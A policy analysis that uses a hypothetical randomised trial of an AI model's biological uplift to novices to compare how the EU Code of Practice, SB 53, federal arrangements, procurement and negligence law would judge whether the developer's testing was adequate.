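Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. It switches off the model's safeguards and randomly assigns 400 novices to attempt a harmless version of the task, 200 using the model and 200 using an internet search. Thirty people succeed with the model and 24 with the search, a difference of 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is −3.7 to 9.7 percentage points.

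The developer decided beforehand that it would release the model with its ordinary safeguards if the upper end of the interval stayed below 10 points. It does so, and publishes its method. The trial has more than twice as many participants as the 2025 laboratory trial, but whether it counts as adequate depends on the regime:

| Regime | What decides whether the trial is adequate | What is missing |
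|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Whether it meets Appendix 3, which the Commission would judge in a dispute | A reference protocol for biological uplift |
| SB 53 and the similar state laws | Mainly whether the developer did what its framework promised | A minimum that every framework must promise |
| SB 813, 2025 version | Whether the certifier's rules accept the trial | The certifier's rules |
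| CAISI agreements | Nothing, though CAISI can run its own tests | A published method and pass mark |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, because its benchmarking covers only hacking | A biological counterpart to the hacking threshold |
| September accord | The outside evaluator's judgement of the company's controls | The standards that the companies have agreed to establish |
| Government purchasing | The terms of the contract | An evaluation standard that agencies can cite |
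| Negligence law | Whether a court thinks the developer took reasonable care | An agreed account of careful testing |

In the EU, the random assignment would be good evidence of internal validity. A dispute would more likely concern external validity. The Commission could argue that trained biologists are more likely to misuse the model, that the novices needed more time to learn to use it, or that a good plan doesn't predict success in the lab. The developer could cite RAND's suggestions, but the Commission wouldn't have to accept them. A reference protocol could settle these points by specifying the participants, their training, the task and the time allowed.

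The protocol might not set the 10-point limit. Under the Code, developers define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so another developer could choose 5 points and reach the opposite decision from the same data. A developer using the protocol would still need an independent evaluator unless an exemption applied.

Under SB 53, two developers could run this same trial and only one of them would have complied. A developer that had promised in its framework to test 500 novices would have broken its promise and might face a penalty. One that had promised only "appropriate testing" would have complied, though a multiple-choice quiz might also have satisfied that promise. The law therefore gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The state could reduce this incentive by requiring every framework to meet a published minimum for biological tests, once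 one exists.

The developer's public statements could also violate SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. "We found no significant uplift" would be accurate, but the interval includes a rise in the success rate from 12 to nearly 22 per cent. STREAM doesn't cover uplift studies, and a reporting standard for them would make it easier to judge whether leaving out the interval was misleading.

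The federal arrangements would barely affect the trial. CAISI might test the model for biological risks and disagree with the developer, but the developer could still release the model. Under the accord, an external evaluator would assess whether the developer's controls work. To meet the accord's terms, the evaluator could either repeat part of the trial or only check that the developer had run it.

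If someone later used the model to injure people, the victims could sue. The developer would argue that it had tested more thoroughly than most competitors. The victims' experts would reply that 400 novices were too few to rule out a near doubling of the success rate, and that a careful company would have added safeguards. A consensus protocol would be strong evidence for whichever side it supported, but it would carry less weight if it was published after the release, because courts generally judge a company's care by what it knew or should have known at the time.
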